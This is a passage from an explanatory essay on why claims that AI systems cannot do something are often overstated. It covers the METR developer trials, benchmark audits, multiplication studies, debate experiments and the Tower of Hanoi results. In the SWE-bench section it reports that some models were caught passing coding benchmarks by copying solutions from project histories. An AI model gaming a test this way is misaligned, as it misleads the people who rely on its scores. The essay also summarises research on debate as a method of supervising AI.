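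Bowman conceded that his explanation was a little too charitable to some authors, and the readers' explanation seems to fit several of his cases better. But neither side counted cases, and Bowman chose most of his examples because they were striking. They show that underclaiming occurs in influential papers, but not how common it is.

### How qualifications get lost

Outside AI, researchers have measured how citations can strengthen a claim without new evidence. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, examined a belief about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The belief is that patients' muscles produce β amyloid, a protein also found in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein damages the muscles. He found 242 papers that addressed the belief, linked by 675 citations that formed 220,553 separate paths of support.

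Citation paths multiply much faster than citations. If each of ten papers cites all the earlier ones, there are 45 citations but 511 paths back to the first paper, which may be the only one with any data. In the network that Greenberg studied, authors rarely cited papers that weakened the belief. Papers without data of their own repeated it, and some authors cited a hypothesis as if it were an established fact.

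Other researchers have found similar patterns. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a network of 72 papers on removing lung tumours that have spread from the bowel, in which a paper that questioned the operation received only two citations. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* applies the method to nearly 3,500 citations of two figures about farming and water, and checks how many citation chains end at a document that gives no source or doesn't make the claim. Nobody seems to have used this method on a claim about what AI cannot do. Bowman's cases resemble Greenberg's "invention", but Bowman looked at single citations rather than a whole network.

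A claim can also lose its qualifications when it is written as a generic, a statement about a whole category without "some" or "most", such as "language models ignore negation". DeJesus, Callanan and colleagues (2019) found at least one generic in the title, highlights or abstract of 89% of 1,149 psychology articles. Articles with small samples were as likely to use generics as those with large samples, and the highlights, which are shorter than the abstracts, contained more generics. In further experiments, readers judged findings more important and more widely applicable when they were stated as generics.

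*Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with 192 laypeople, 240 people with graduate or professional degrees and two language models. All of them rated the same 18 findings from psychology and biomedicine, worded as a generic, in the past tense or with a hedge such as "might". The effects were modest: on a five-point scale of how widely a finding applies, readers rated the past-tense versions 0.36 points lower than the generics and the hedged versions 0.30 points lower. Laypeople also took generics to apply more widely than most scientists did, so a scientist who writes "statins reduce heart attacks" may mean something narrower than the public understands. Readers probably interpret "AI cannot plan" in the same way, but neither study included findings about AI.

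Many people now read research through chatbot-written summaries. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 such summaries by ten models with the original texts. They counted a conclusion as broadened if the summary introduced an unquantified claim about a whole group, changed the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into a recommendation. For example, researchers had reported that the drug dulaglutide was better than a placebo over 26 weeks, at two doses, in young people with type 2 diabetes. Meta's Llama 3.3 described the drug in its summary as "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group.

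Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion, but 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them did. When the prompt told the model not to introduce inaccuracies, the number rose to 80. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 31 summaries with broad conclusions without that instruction and 24 with it. For full articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries medical experts wrote for other doctors.

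These results probably overstate the harm, because changing "reduced" to "reduces" can be reasonable when the evidence is good, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether it was. The models are also at least a year and a half old. The texts came from general science and medical journals, so it is unclear whether a chatbot would turn "this model failed" into "models cannot" as readily.

### Who is most certain?

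The sociologist Donald MacKenzie suggested that certainty also depends on how close people are to the research. *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), his history of missile guidance, describes a "certainty trough". The engineers who produced a missile's accuracy figures knew how many assumptions went into them and privately doubted them. Opponents of the missile and supporters of rival weapons doubted them too. The people with the fewest doubts were in between, committed to the programme but not involved in producing the figures.

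Certainty therefore rises with distance from the laboratory, then falls among people who distrust the whole enterprise. For a claim that AI has failed, the most certain people would be those who want to use the result but did not run the test, such as advocates of a rival approach. The symbolic AI researchers who treated *Perceptrons* as the end of an argument would fit. But MacKenzie's curve is a rough sketch based on interviews about one technology. The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen found that some of the climate modellers closest to a model were too attached to it to see its faults. People who build AI evaluations may be just as attached to them, and nobody has tested MacKenzie's idea systematically on AI research.

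### The developers who were slower with AI

In July 2025 METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published a trial that many people remember as proof that AI slows programmers down. For the trial, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers. On average, they had worked for five years on their projects, which contained more than a million lines of code. The trial worked like this:

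1. Each developer listed real jobs that needed doing, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI.
2. A simulated coin toss decided whether AI was allowed for that job.
3. The developer did the work, usually while recording the screen, and reported how long it took, including any changes that a reviewer asked for.

When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Earlier studies had often counted lines of code or completed changes, which can increase just because people write longer code or split a job into pieces. The study largely avoided this problem by fixing the list of jobs before randomly choosing which ones allowed AI.

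The researchers measured the change in time as

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1.

For the 246 jobs, the raw averages give an S of +34%. But developers had forecast that the jobs in the AI group would be slightly harder, and adjusting for this reduces the figure to +19%, with a 95% confidence interval from +2% to +39%. At +19%, a job that took an hour without AI would take about 71 minutes with it. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still estimated a cut of 20%. Economics specialists had predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning specialists had predicted 38%.

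The lower end of the interval is close to zero, so the evidence for the slowdown is not very strong. The gap between what people believed and what happened is much larger and better supported.

Becker and colleagues then looked at 21 factors that might explain the result. They found evidence that five contributed: the developers' optimism about AI, their familiarity with the code, the size and complexity of the projects, the unreliability of the AI's output (developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions), and the AI's lack of unwritten knowledge about each project. The evidence was unclear for ten factors, including skill with the tools, and counted against the other six. Developers did not obviously improve over their first 50 hours with Cursor. They seemed to work faster with AI after that, but there was too little data to be sure.

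This part of the work came from interviews, recordings and comparisons between groups of jobs. The researchers didn't change one factor and run the trial again, so none of the five is an established cause, and they called the analysis speculative themselves. They were also unusually explicit about what they had not shown. They listed six claims for which they provided no evidence:

- AI does not speed up many or most software developers.
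- AI does not speed up people in other kinds of work.
- AI will not speed up these developers in the near future.
- There is no better way to use existing AI that would speed them up.
- Developers with much more experience of AI would not be faster with it.
- AI does not speed up these developers on any tasks.

They even expected that more reliable or better-elicited systems could reverse the result in the same setting.

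### From the trial to the headlines

METR expected many people to see the main chart without opening the paper, so it tried to prevent the misreading in the chart itself. METR (2025) later explained that its staff had considered titling the chart "Developers Overestimate Speedup", because this finding was stronger and more likely to hold elsewhere. They decided that this title would hide the slowdown, a real result that was in some tension with METR's earlier research on how quickly AI was improving. So they kept the slowdown in the title and added as much context as would fit, including the developers' experience and the size of the projects.

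Some press coverage was careful. Reuters limited its headline to "some experienced software developers", and TechCrunch wrote that the tools "may not speed up every developer". Bloggers who knew the subject well were often less careful. The day after the study appeared, Goedecke wrote in the opening paragraph of *METR's AI productivity study is really good* that AI had "slowed engineers down". Domenic Denicola, who had taken part in the trial, also wrote of "developers using AI", although he included the number of tasks and the confidence interval.

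By 2026, little more than the study's number was still being repeated. Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* described the study as showing that "developers who used AI tools were 20% slower than those who didn't". METR itself had rounded the figure to 20%, but the sentence also changes the design. The trial compared the same developers on different jobs, rather than developers who used AI with developers who didn't. These few examples can't show how most people understood the result, but they suggest that people can forget a qualification even when headlines include it.

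METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals are consistent with AI having no effect on completion time.

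METR considered even these estimates unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they were holding back some tasks in case the coin toss ruled AI out. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made this worse. Suppose AI saves 4% of the time on the tasks developers submit but 50% on the ones they hold back, and they hold back 20% of their tasks. If all the tasks take equally long without AI, the real saving is 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 50% ≈ 13%, about three times the trial's estimate. METR thought it likely that AI was helping developers more than it had a year earlier, but called its data "only very weak evidence" of how much.

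People misread the follow-up in both directions. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objected to posts that presented it as proof of an 18% productivity boost. In August 2026, *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, described the estimate for the original developers as "essentially unchanged", although it had gone from 19% slower to 18% faster. This mistake may come from METR's phrase "a speedup of -18%", where the minus sign means less time. A hurried reader could easily take it for a slowdown of about the same size as before.

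More recent estimates are higher but rest on weaker designs. Thomas Kwa of METR estimated that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, based on the company's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024 (Kwa 2026). His calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, the kind of assumption the 2025 trial was designed to avoid, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

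### Did 95% of company AI projects fail?

In August 2025 *Fortune* reported that 95% of generative AI pilots at companies were failing. The figure came from *The GenAI Divide*, a report by MIT's NANDA project, whose researchers had reviewed about 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 business leaders at conferences.

The 5% were organisations that had successfully put a specialised AI tool into use. In the same chart, 60% of organisations had looked into such tools and only 20% had run a pilot. If these figures are right, 75% of the organisations that ran a pilot failed. The other 80% of organisations had never run a pilot, so they hadn't failed at one. For general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, 50% had run a pilot and 40% had adopted the tool, so four out of five of those pilots succeeded.

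The NANDA researchers made the mistake before *Fortune* did, writing that only 5% of pilots were producing substantial value and that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return". Yet they counted a specialised tool as a success only if users or executives reported a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. A company whose staff saved a little time each week, without anyone measuring it, could have ended up among the 95%. The researchers also noted that the figures came from interviews rather than company accounts. They blamed tools that do not learn from feedback, but had not tested this by giving companies better ones. Their project also develops infrastructure for AI agents, the kind of system they recommended.

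## How can one find out why a system failed?

The best way is to change the suspected causes one at a time, as with the noisy pump in the dairy example. Suppose a language model gets only 1% of four-digit multiplications right. There are five main explanations, and a different experiment bears on each:

| Explanation | What to change | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | The prompt, the tools or the room to write out steps | The same model scores much higher |
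| Task demands | The way the model has to give its answer | The score rises although the sums are the same |
| A faulty test | The questions or the scoring, once people have checked them | Answers marked wrong turn out to be right |
| A flaw in training | The training examples or the training signal | A network of the same design learns to multiply |
| A missing ability | All of the above, one after another | The score stays low |

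Several of these explanations can be true at once. For example, a badly trained model really lacks the ability, even if another network of the same design could acquire it. A missing ability is the only explanation on the list that no single experiment can confirm.

### Chain of thought on BIG-Bench Hard

In 2022 a group of 450 researchers published BIG-Bench, a collection of 204 tasks intended to be beyond the language models of the time. According to *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024), the best models averaged less than 20 on a scale where human experts would score close to 100. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) explains that the compilers of BIG-Bench Hard, a subset of 23 tasks, left out every task on which a model had already beaten the average human rater, as well as tasks with too few examples or no simple way to score them.

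The compilers, Mirac Suzgun and colleagues, then added worked steps to the few example questions and answers in the prompts, so that the models would write a chain of thought before answering. With the new prompts, Google's PaLM beat the average rater on 10 of the 23 tasks, and OpenAI's Codex did so on 17. Nobody had retrained the models, so weak elicitation explains a good part of the earlier failure.

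It is less clear why the worked steps helped. They demonstrate a method, but they also let the model do more computation before it answers. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* tested the first explanation by putting illogical steps in the examples, and scores rose by about as much as with correct steps. The models were therefore not just copying a correct method.

In *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners* (2023), chain-of-thought prompting generally did not raise the scores of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a smaller model on abstract pattern puzzles, and all three did worse on one set of multiple-choice puzzles. The paper took this as a sign that the prompt mattered little and the models were bad at reasoning. The result is some evidence against weak elicitation as the cause of the failures, but it comes from one prompting technique.

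Low scores on BIG-Bench Hard can also overstate a model's ability. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) points out that the questions in 8 of the 23 tasks have only two possible answers, so a model that guesses will get about half of them right.

### Did the people get more help?

Researchers can easily overlook task demands when they compare models with people. Yair Lakretz and colleagues tested whether language models could match verbs to subjects in nested sentences such as "The dogs that the girl near the boats feeds are asleep". The verb "feeds" must agree with "girl", although "boats" is closer. The models handled the hardest sentences less reliably than people did.

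Andrew Lampinen of DeepMind noticed that the people had received instructions and training, while the models had seen the sentences with no preparation. He gave large models a short prompt that contained much less than the human training. They then did better than the people had, and could handle deeper nesting than the people had been tested on. He also reanalysed the human results and found that people may have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences at first.

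In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) measured the effect of task demands on 13 open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. To test grammar, they showed a model two sentences, one ending in "that chair" and the other in "that chairs", and asked it to reply 1 or 2 for the more correct one. They also compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the two sentences, without asking it a question. Both methods test knowledge of grammar, but only the first requires the model to understand a question and reply in a particular format.

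Hu and Frank made similar comparisons for predicting the last word of a passage and for two kinds of reasoning puzzle. The less demanding methods gave higher scores overall, and the gap tended to be wider for smaller models, a difference that was statistically significant in three of the four areas. They also tested copies of one model saved during its training, and the less demanding methods revealed its abilities earlier in training.

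A less demanding test can overstate a model's ability, though. In one of the puzzles, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3. On puzzles of this type, the smallest models slightly preferred the right answer to the tempting one, but they much preferred answers that were neither. A test that offered only those two options would credit these models with solving puzzles they would get wrong if they had to write the answer.

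### When the test is wrong

In the SWE-bench family of benchmarks, a model receives the code of a real software project and a description of a problem to fix. Automated tests then check whether the fix works, but they can require things that aren't in the description.

OpenAI tried to prevent this in 2024. Three experts examined each of 1,699 problems, and the company kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. But in February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported an audit of 138 of these problems, which the company's o3 model had not consistently solved. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 82, had checks that rejected working solutions. Those make up 16% of the benchmark, so a perfect programmer who couldn't guess the hidden requirements might score only 84%. OpenAI also found that the leading models could reproduce some of the original human fixes,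 which made high scores unreliable too.

OpenAI selected problems that a model had failed, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. An audit of failures also can't reveal checks that let bad code through.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but later withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* reported that the best pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Its audit found that about 30% of the tasks were broken. If every broken task rejected every correct solution, no model could honestly score above about 70%. So either models can still pass some of the broken tasks, or some models passed without solving the problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives evidence of the latter, reporting that the ranking firm Artificial Analysis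 had already dropped the benchmark after catching models copying solutions from the projects' records of past changes. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit of the whole set, which put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. Some required the model to guess the exact name the original programmer had given a piece of code.

Scoring can go wrong even when the questions are good. In *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, an automatic scorer put DeepSeek's models 7.89 percentage points behind Qwen's on mathematics problems. Three other language models then rechecked some of the rejected answers, and counting those that all three judged correct put DeepSeek's models 6.89 points ahead. But the recheck covered 70 of DeepSeek's answers and only 24 of Qwen's. Another 49 of Qwen's 450 outputs had reached the length limit before giving an answer, so they could not be rechecked,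 and nobody reran those problems with a higher limit. The original scores therefore reflected scoring errors and the length limit as well as differences in ability.

### Why couldn't transformers multiply?

Multiplication is the best example of a failure whose cause researchers eventually tested. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, found that GPT-4 got only 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right. To see whether practice would help, they trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but failed on larger ones. Training it on written working produced the same pattern. They also continued training long after the scores had levelled off, because networks occasionally start to generalise very late, but this extra training, which cost about $90,000, made no difference.

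Dziri and colleagues proposed two causes. The first was that transformers match patterns from their training data instead of learning a general procedure. In support, they found that the steps needed for a problem had appeared more often in the training data when the model solved it than when it failed. The second was that mistakes accumulate. If each of n steps goes wrong with probability ε and mistakes never cancel out, the chance of a correct answer is (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, this is about 37%.

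The formula is correct under those assumptions, but it applies to anyone who makes occasional mistakes, including a person working by hand, and it doesn't show how small ε can become. Dziri and colleagues did not test either cause by changing it. They wrote that transformers "could be inherently limited" on such tasks, and acknowledged that their budget kept them from trying more data or longer training. But they also called the difficulty a fundamental challenge that step-by-step instruction could not resolve, which was more than their experiments had shown.

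A year later, one of the paper's authors, Yejin Choi, helped to develop a better way of training. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, described it as follows:

1. Train the model to write out all its working before the answer. For 12 × 34, the working is 48 + 360.
2. Delete the first few tokens of the working from the training examples, and continue training.
3. Repeat until no working is left and the model gives the answer immediately.

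They used GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019 with only 117 million adjustable weights. The table shows how many problems it got right after each kind of training:

| Digits in each number | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Working gradually removed | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| Working written out | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The network was the same in every row, so it must have been large enough to multiply nine-digit numbers without writing anything down, and the obstacle was in the training. But with 11-digit numbers, the model could not learn to do all the steps without writing them down. Deng and colleagues also trained and tested it on numbers of the same length, so they overcame the failure to learn multiplication at a given size but not the failure on problems larger than those in training, which *Faith and Fate* had emphasised.

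### The running sum

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) investigated why the gradual method worked when ordinary training did not. They trained small two-layer networks to multiply four-digit numbers, and got fewer than 1% of the answers right with ordinary training and all of them right with the gradual method. The ordinary network still got about 81% of the individual digits right, because it learned the digits at both ends of the answer but never learned most of the middle ones. A 12-layer network did no better, which is good evidence that size was not the problem.

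The middle digits are the hardest because they depend on the most information. Number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at 0, and call them aᵢ and bⱼ. Column k of a long multiplication then has the total

sₖ = the sum of aᵢ × bⱼ over all pairs with i + j = k.

Adding the carry from the previous column to the current column's total gives the running sum, ĉₖ = sₖ + rₖ₋₁. Its last digit goes into the answer, and the rest becomes the next carry, rₖ. For 12 × 34, the column totals are 8, 10 and 3. The first column gives 8 with nothing to carry, the second gives 0 and carries 1, and the third gives 3 + 1 = 4, so the answer is 408. A network that tracks the running sum has all the information needed for both the current digit and the next carry.

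Bai and colleagues tried to read the running sum from the networks' internal activity with a simple linear formula. This worked much better in the network that could multiply. That was only a correlation, so they gave an ordinary network the additional task of predicting the running sum at each digit during training. It then got 99% of the multiplications right without ever seeing any written working.

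This establishes that the network could multiply but failed because ordinary training had not led it to calculate the running sum. Bai and colleagues described the underlying problem as one of "long-range dependencies", meaning that a digit of the answer depends on digits far away in the question. Their experiment supports this explanation less directly, because the extra task both encouraged the network to connect distant digits and specified which intermediate number to calculate. Either could have made the difference.

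A much simpler change, putting a space between the digits, also works. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (Satariyan, Cousin and Biau, 2026) tested this by training six-layer networks on four-digit multiplication. Accuracy was 1% in the only run without spaces, and 78%, 80% and 89% in the three runs with them. Even with a single run for comparison, the difference is so large that chance is an unlikely explanation. The running-sum task is therefore only one way to make multiplication learnable.

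The networks seem to use the spaces to hold the carry. Satariyan and colleagues replaced the internal state at the space before a digit with the state from a problem that had a different carry. For one middle column, the digit changed to fit the new carry in up to 84% of cases. They suggest that a space lets the network work out the next digit without having to represent the previous one at the same time. But spaces also provide extra positions for computation and might help to line up the columns. They did not test these explanations against each other, but they proposed experiments that would, such as putting spaces only in the answer.

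Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, goes further and argues that the long-range problem comes from writing numbers in a line. Wei put the products of all pairs of binary digits on a grid, where each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells. A tiny network with 321 weights learned the rule from numbers of up to six binary digits, and then made no mistakes on sampled problems with numbers of up to 4,096 binary digits. Transformers learned to carry out each step on the same grid, but failed when they had to repeat it on larger grids. However, the grid already contained the products of the digits, and Wei trained the network on the correct result of every step. The experiment shows that multiplication doesn't have to involve distant digits, but they may still have been the obstacle for a transformer that reads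 the numbers in a line.

The problem of longer numbers is only partly solved. *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025) reports that specially formatted data had helped transformers handle numbers two or three times as long as those they trained on, with high but not perfect accuracy. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) got much further with Mamba, a different type of network, by letting it use an external tool. After training on multiplications in which one factor had up to 20 digits, Mamba could multiply when that factor had as many as 1,000. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) also got transformers to do harder multiplications than they had trained on, but it let them write out their working.

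Commercial models have trouble with long numbers too, even in addition. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. All three became less accurate as the numbers grew. Depending on the model, 63% to 92% of the errors fitted one of two patterns. The model had either shifted one number sideways or carried wrongly where a column added up to 9 or 10. The carrying errors looked random and independent, so in this case the formula (1 − ε)ⁿ describes the data well.

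GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three. The cause may be that it reads digits in groups of three from the left, so if any are left over, the groups don't match the usual division into thousands and millions. Bie and colleagues inferred this from the pattern of errors. They also cite an experiment by Singh and Strouse, who used separators to make GPT-4 group digits from the right and found that its accuracy improved. That experiment is stronger evidence because it changed the grouping. Most of Gemini's errors disappeared when it could run code, and the rest came from not using the tool or copying its answer incorrectly.

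### Does debate help a human judge?

One can investigate the failure of a method in the same way. Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, is a method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge, in the hope that it is easier to expose a lie than to defend one. In the earliest of the experiments described here, people debated instead of AI systems.

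Alicia Parrish and colleagues published two null results on debate in 2022. People who knew a long text wrote arguments for a right and a wrong answer to a hard question about it, and judges who had not read the whole text chose between the answers. The arguments did not make the judges more accurate, and neither did a second round of counter-arguments. Extracts that people had picked from the text did help, so the questions were not simply too hard for the judges. Parrish and colleagues concluded that debate was not a helpful format for this kind of reading question.

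In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues found that debate helped judges answer the same type of question. Their judges couldn't read the text, but could follow a longer exchange between human debaters who quoted from it. The judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from a single adviser who might be defending the wrong answer. Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the debaters with language models in 2024. Human judges chose correctly 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without any help.

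The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues also used language models as judges, with mixed results. Debate worked better than a single adviser on every type of task when the adviser had to defend a randomly chosen answer. Compared with a judge answering alone, though, debate helped reliably only when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Parrish compared debate with no arguments at all, while Michael compared it with a possibly dishonest adviser, and debate could fail the first comparison and pass the second. The studies also differ in several other ways, only some of which anyone tested:

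| Difference | Evidence that it matters |
|---|---|
| Two rounds of argument instead of one | Parrish tested this and found no benefit |
| Two opponents instead of one adviser | Michael, Khan and Kenton tested this, and judges did better with two |
| More persuasive debaters | Khan tested this and found that judges became more accurate; Kenton found a smaller effect |
| A text that only the debaters can read | Kenton compared tasks with and without one, but the tasks differed in other ways too |
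| Longer exchanges and better human debaters | A guess about why Michael succeeded where Parrish did not, since the two studies differed in both at once |

In 2025, Salman Rahman and colleagues found that debates between AI systems helped people judge disputed claims about COVID-19 better than a single AI adviser did. The same year, Gabriel Recchia and colleagues tested simpler ways of helping people check a model's answers and found no overall benefit, though arguments for both sides did help when the model was wrong. They also reanalysed some earlier, more optimistic results and concluded that the human judges had probably done well partly because they knew things the models didn't. If so, this advantage will shrink as models improve. The null results of 2022 were therefore too narrow to rule out debate, but the later successes don't show that it will work with systems far more capable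 than the judge.

### Can one always blame elicitation?

People who believe that a model has an ability can respond to any failure by saying that a better prompt would have worked. Nobody can try every prompt, so it is impossible to refute them completely. But their explanation becomes less likely with every serious attempt that fails. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the model has the ability, and that a good attempt would reveal it half the time. After five independent failures, and not just five versions of one prompt, the chance that the model has the ability is

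0.5 × 0.5⁵ / (0.5 × 0.5⁵ + 0.5) = 1/33 ≈ 3%.

Some kinds of evidence are especially useful for showing that an ability is missing:

- People or other systems pass the same test, and somebody has checked the scoring.
- The model also fails a version with fewer task demands.
- Several teams have tried different prompts and tools with a stated budget, and extra effort no longer raises the score.
- A small amount of training on the task doesn't help.
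- Researchers can look inside the model and find no trace of something that the task requires, such as the running sum.

Not all of these methods are available for every model. Outsiders usually can't examine the inside of a commercial model, for instance. Even when they can, a probe may miss information that the network stores in an unexpected form.

Training can either reveal an ability or create it, so evidence from training needs particular care. If a model learns to multiply from twenty examples, it could probably almost do so already. Deng and colleagues used 808,000 examples for each size of problem, so it is more reasonable to say that they taught GPT-2 Small to multiply. Before that, the model lacked the ability to multiply nine-digit numbers without writing out the steps, and better prompts would probably not have helped. It would still have been wrong to conclude that a transformer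 of that size could never learn.

Anyone who still blames elicitation after this kind of evidence should say what they would change and how much they expect the score to rise. Other people can then run the experiment, and a smaller rise than predicted would count against the explanation.

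## Did reasoning models collapse on the Tower of Hanoi?

Yes, their scores collapsed. In 2025, researchers at Apple found that models that could solve this puzzle with five disks almost never solved it with nine. Most of the evidence suggests that they failed because mistakes built up over a long answer, although many readers took the result as proof that the models could not reason. Some of the study's other failures are harder to explain as a buildup of mistakes.

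### Four puzzles that can grow

Reasoning models are language models that developers have trained, usually by rewarding correct answers, to write a long chain of thought before they reply. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested them on puzzles because scores on mathematics exams are hard to interpret. Models did worse on the 2025 edition of an American school competition than on the 2024 edition, although people did better, which suggests that the models had seen some of the older questions in training. With a puzzle, a researcher can add pieces without changing the rules. The four puzzles were:

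- **Tower of Hanoi:** Move a stack of n disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- **Checker Jumping:** Swap n red and n blue checkers that stand in a row with one empty space between the colours. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing:** Take n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
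- **Blocks World:** Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern by moving only the top blocks.

The paper mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. OpenAI's o3-mini took some of the tests. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A simulator checked every move, and one illegal move made the whole attempt a failure.

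On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, both kinds scored zero, so the long chain of thought had only raised the puzzle size at which the models collapsed.

Shojaee and colleagues also found that as the puzzles grew, the reasoning models at first wrote longer chains of thought, but near the point of collapse they wrote shorter ones, although they had plenty of tokens left. The shortening was clearest in o3-mini. The models still collapsed at about the same puzzle size when the prompt included an algorithm for solving the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping.

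### From the conclusion to the headlines

Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning", though they acknowledged that their puzzles were "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks". They qualified the conclusion with "may", but it covers a whole method and is based on a handful of models. The paper's title suggests an even stronger conclusion.

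Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, write that people quickly took sides. Critics of AI treated the results as definitive evidence that reasoning models cannot reason, while defenders dismissed the experiments as flawed. The *Guardian* published an article by the psychologist Gary Marcus headlined "When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do". A *Wall Street Journal* headline read "Why Superintelligent AI Isn't Taking Over Anytime Soon".

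A child can solve the Tower of Hanoi with three disks, which takes seven moves. The models collapsed at around eight disks, which takes 255 moves, and Apple had not tested how many children or adults can list those moves without a mistake. The second headline is a forecast about superintelligence, but the result covers only four puzzles.

### Did the models run out of room?

The best-known reply was Alex Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Lawsen had the idea and ran the experiments, but says that Claude Opus did most of the writing. He argued that the failures came from the design of the tests. His first objection was that the answers were too long to fit within the models' output limits.

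A move takes about 10 tokens to write. Twelve disks need 4,095 moves, or about 41,000 tokens, which fits within the 64,000-token limit and leaves some room for a chain of thought. Thirteen disks need about 82,000 tokens, so failure was certain at that size and above. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed those sizes from the paper. But eight disks need only about 2,600 tokens, and most of the models had collapsed before the limit mattered.

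An earlier version of Lawsen's comment assumed that models write out the full list again at every step, which put the limit at about seven disks, very close to the observed collapse. Commenters pointed out that models don't do this. Lawsen corrected the calculation and conceded that the collapse comes "well before these theoretical limits", but argued that the models were deciding to stop early. He cited an output containing the line "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here."

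This probably accounts for some failures, but stopping early doesn't explain wrong moves. In the revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues report that the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, and within the first 100 or so of 1,023 with ten. *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* recommends recording how each output ended separately from whether it was correct. Reporting those counts for every puzzle would have settled much of this argument.

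Lawsen's second objection was correct. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, and the Apple team had scored the models as failing these unsolvable puzzles. The team dropped these puzzles from the revised paper, though it said only that the "puzzle dynamics shift considerably" at that size. It also pointed out that most of the models were already failing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

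Finally, Lawsen asked several models to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They did this with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, although he ran too few trials to give a reliable figure. The program is a standard textbook exercise, so the models may have memorized it. The result is good evidence that the models can state the method, but it doesn't test whether they can carry it out.

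### A few moves at a time

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the output-limit explanation. They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for a fixed number of moves, then started a new prompt from the position it had reached. This kept each answer short, but the model still failed consistently from about eight disks up, in ten attempts at each size. Two copies of the model taking turns began to struggle at four disks, and often moved disks legally back and forth without ever finishing.

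For River Crossing, they kept only puzzles that have solutions, and Gemini solved some with as many as 100 pairs. Those puzzles need hardly any planning because the boat holds four, so one pair can ferry the other 99 across one pair at a time, in 197 crossings. Gemini did worst with five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of crossings work.
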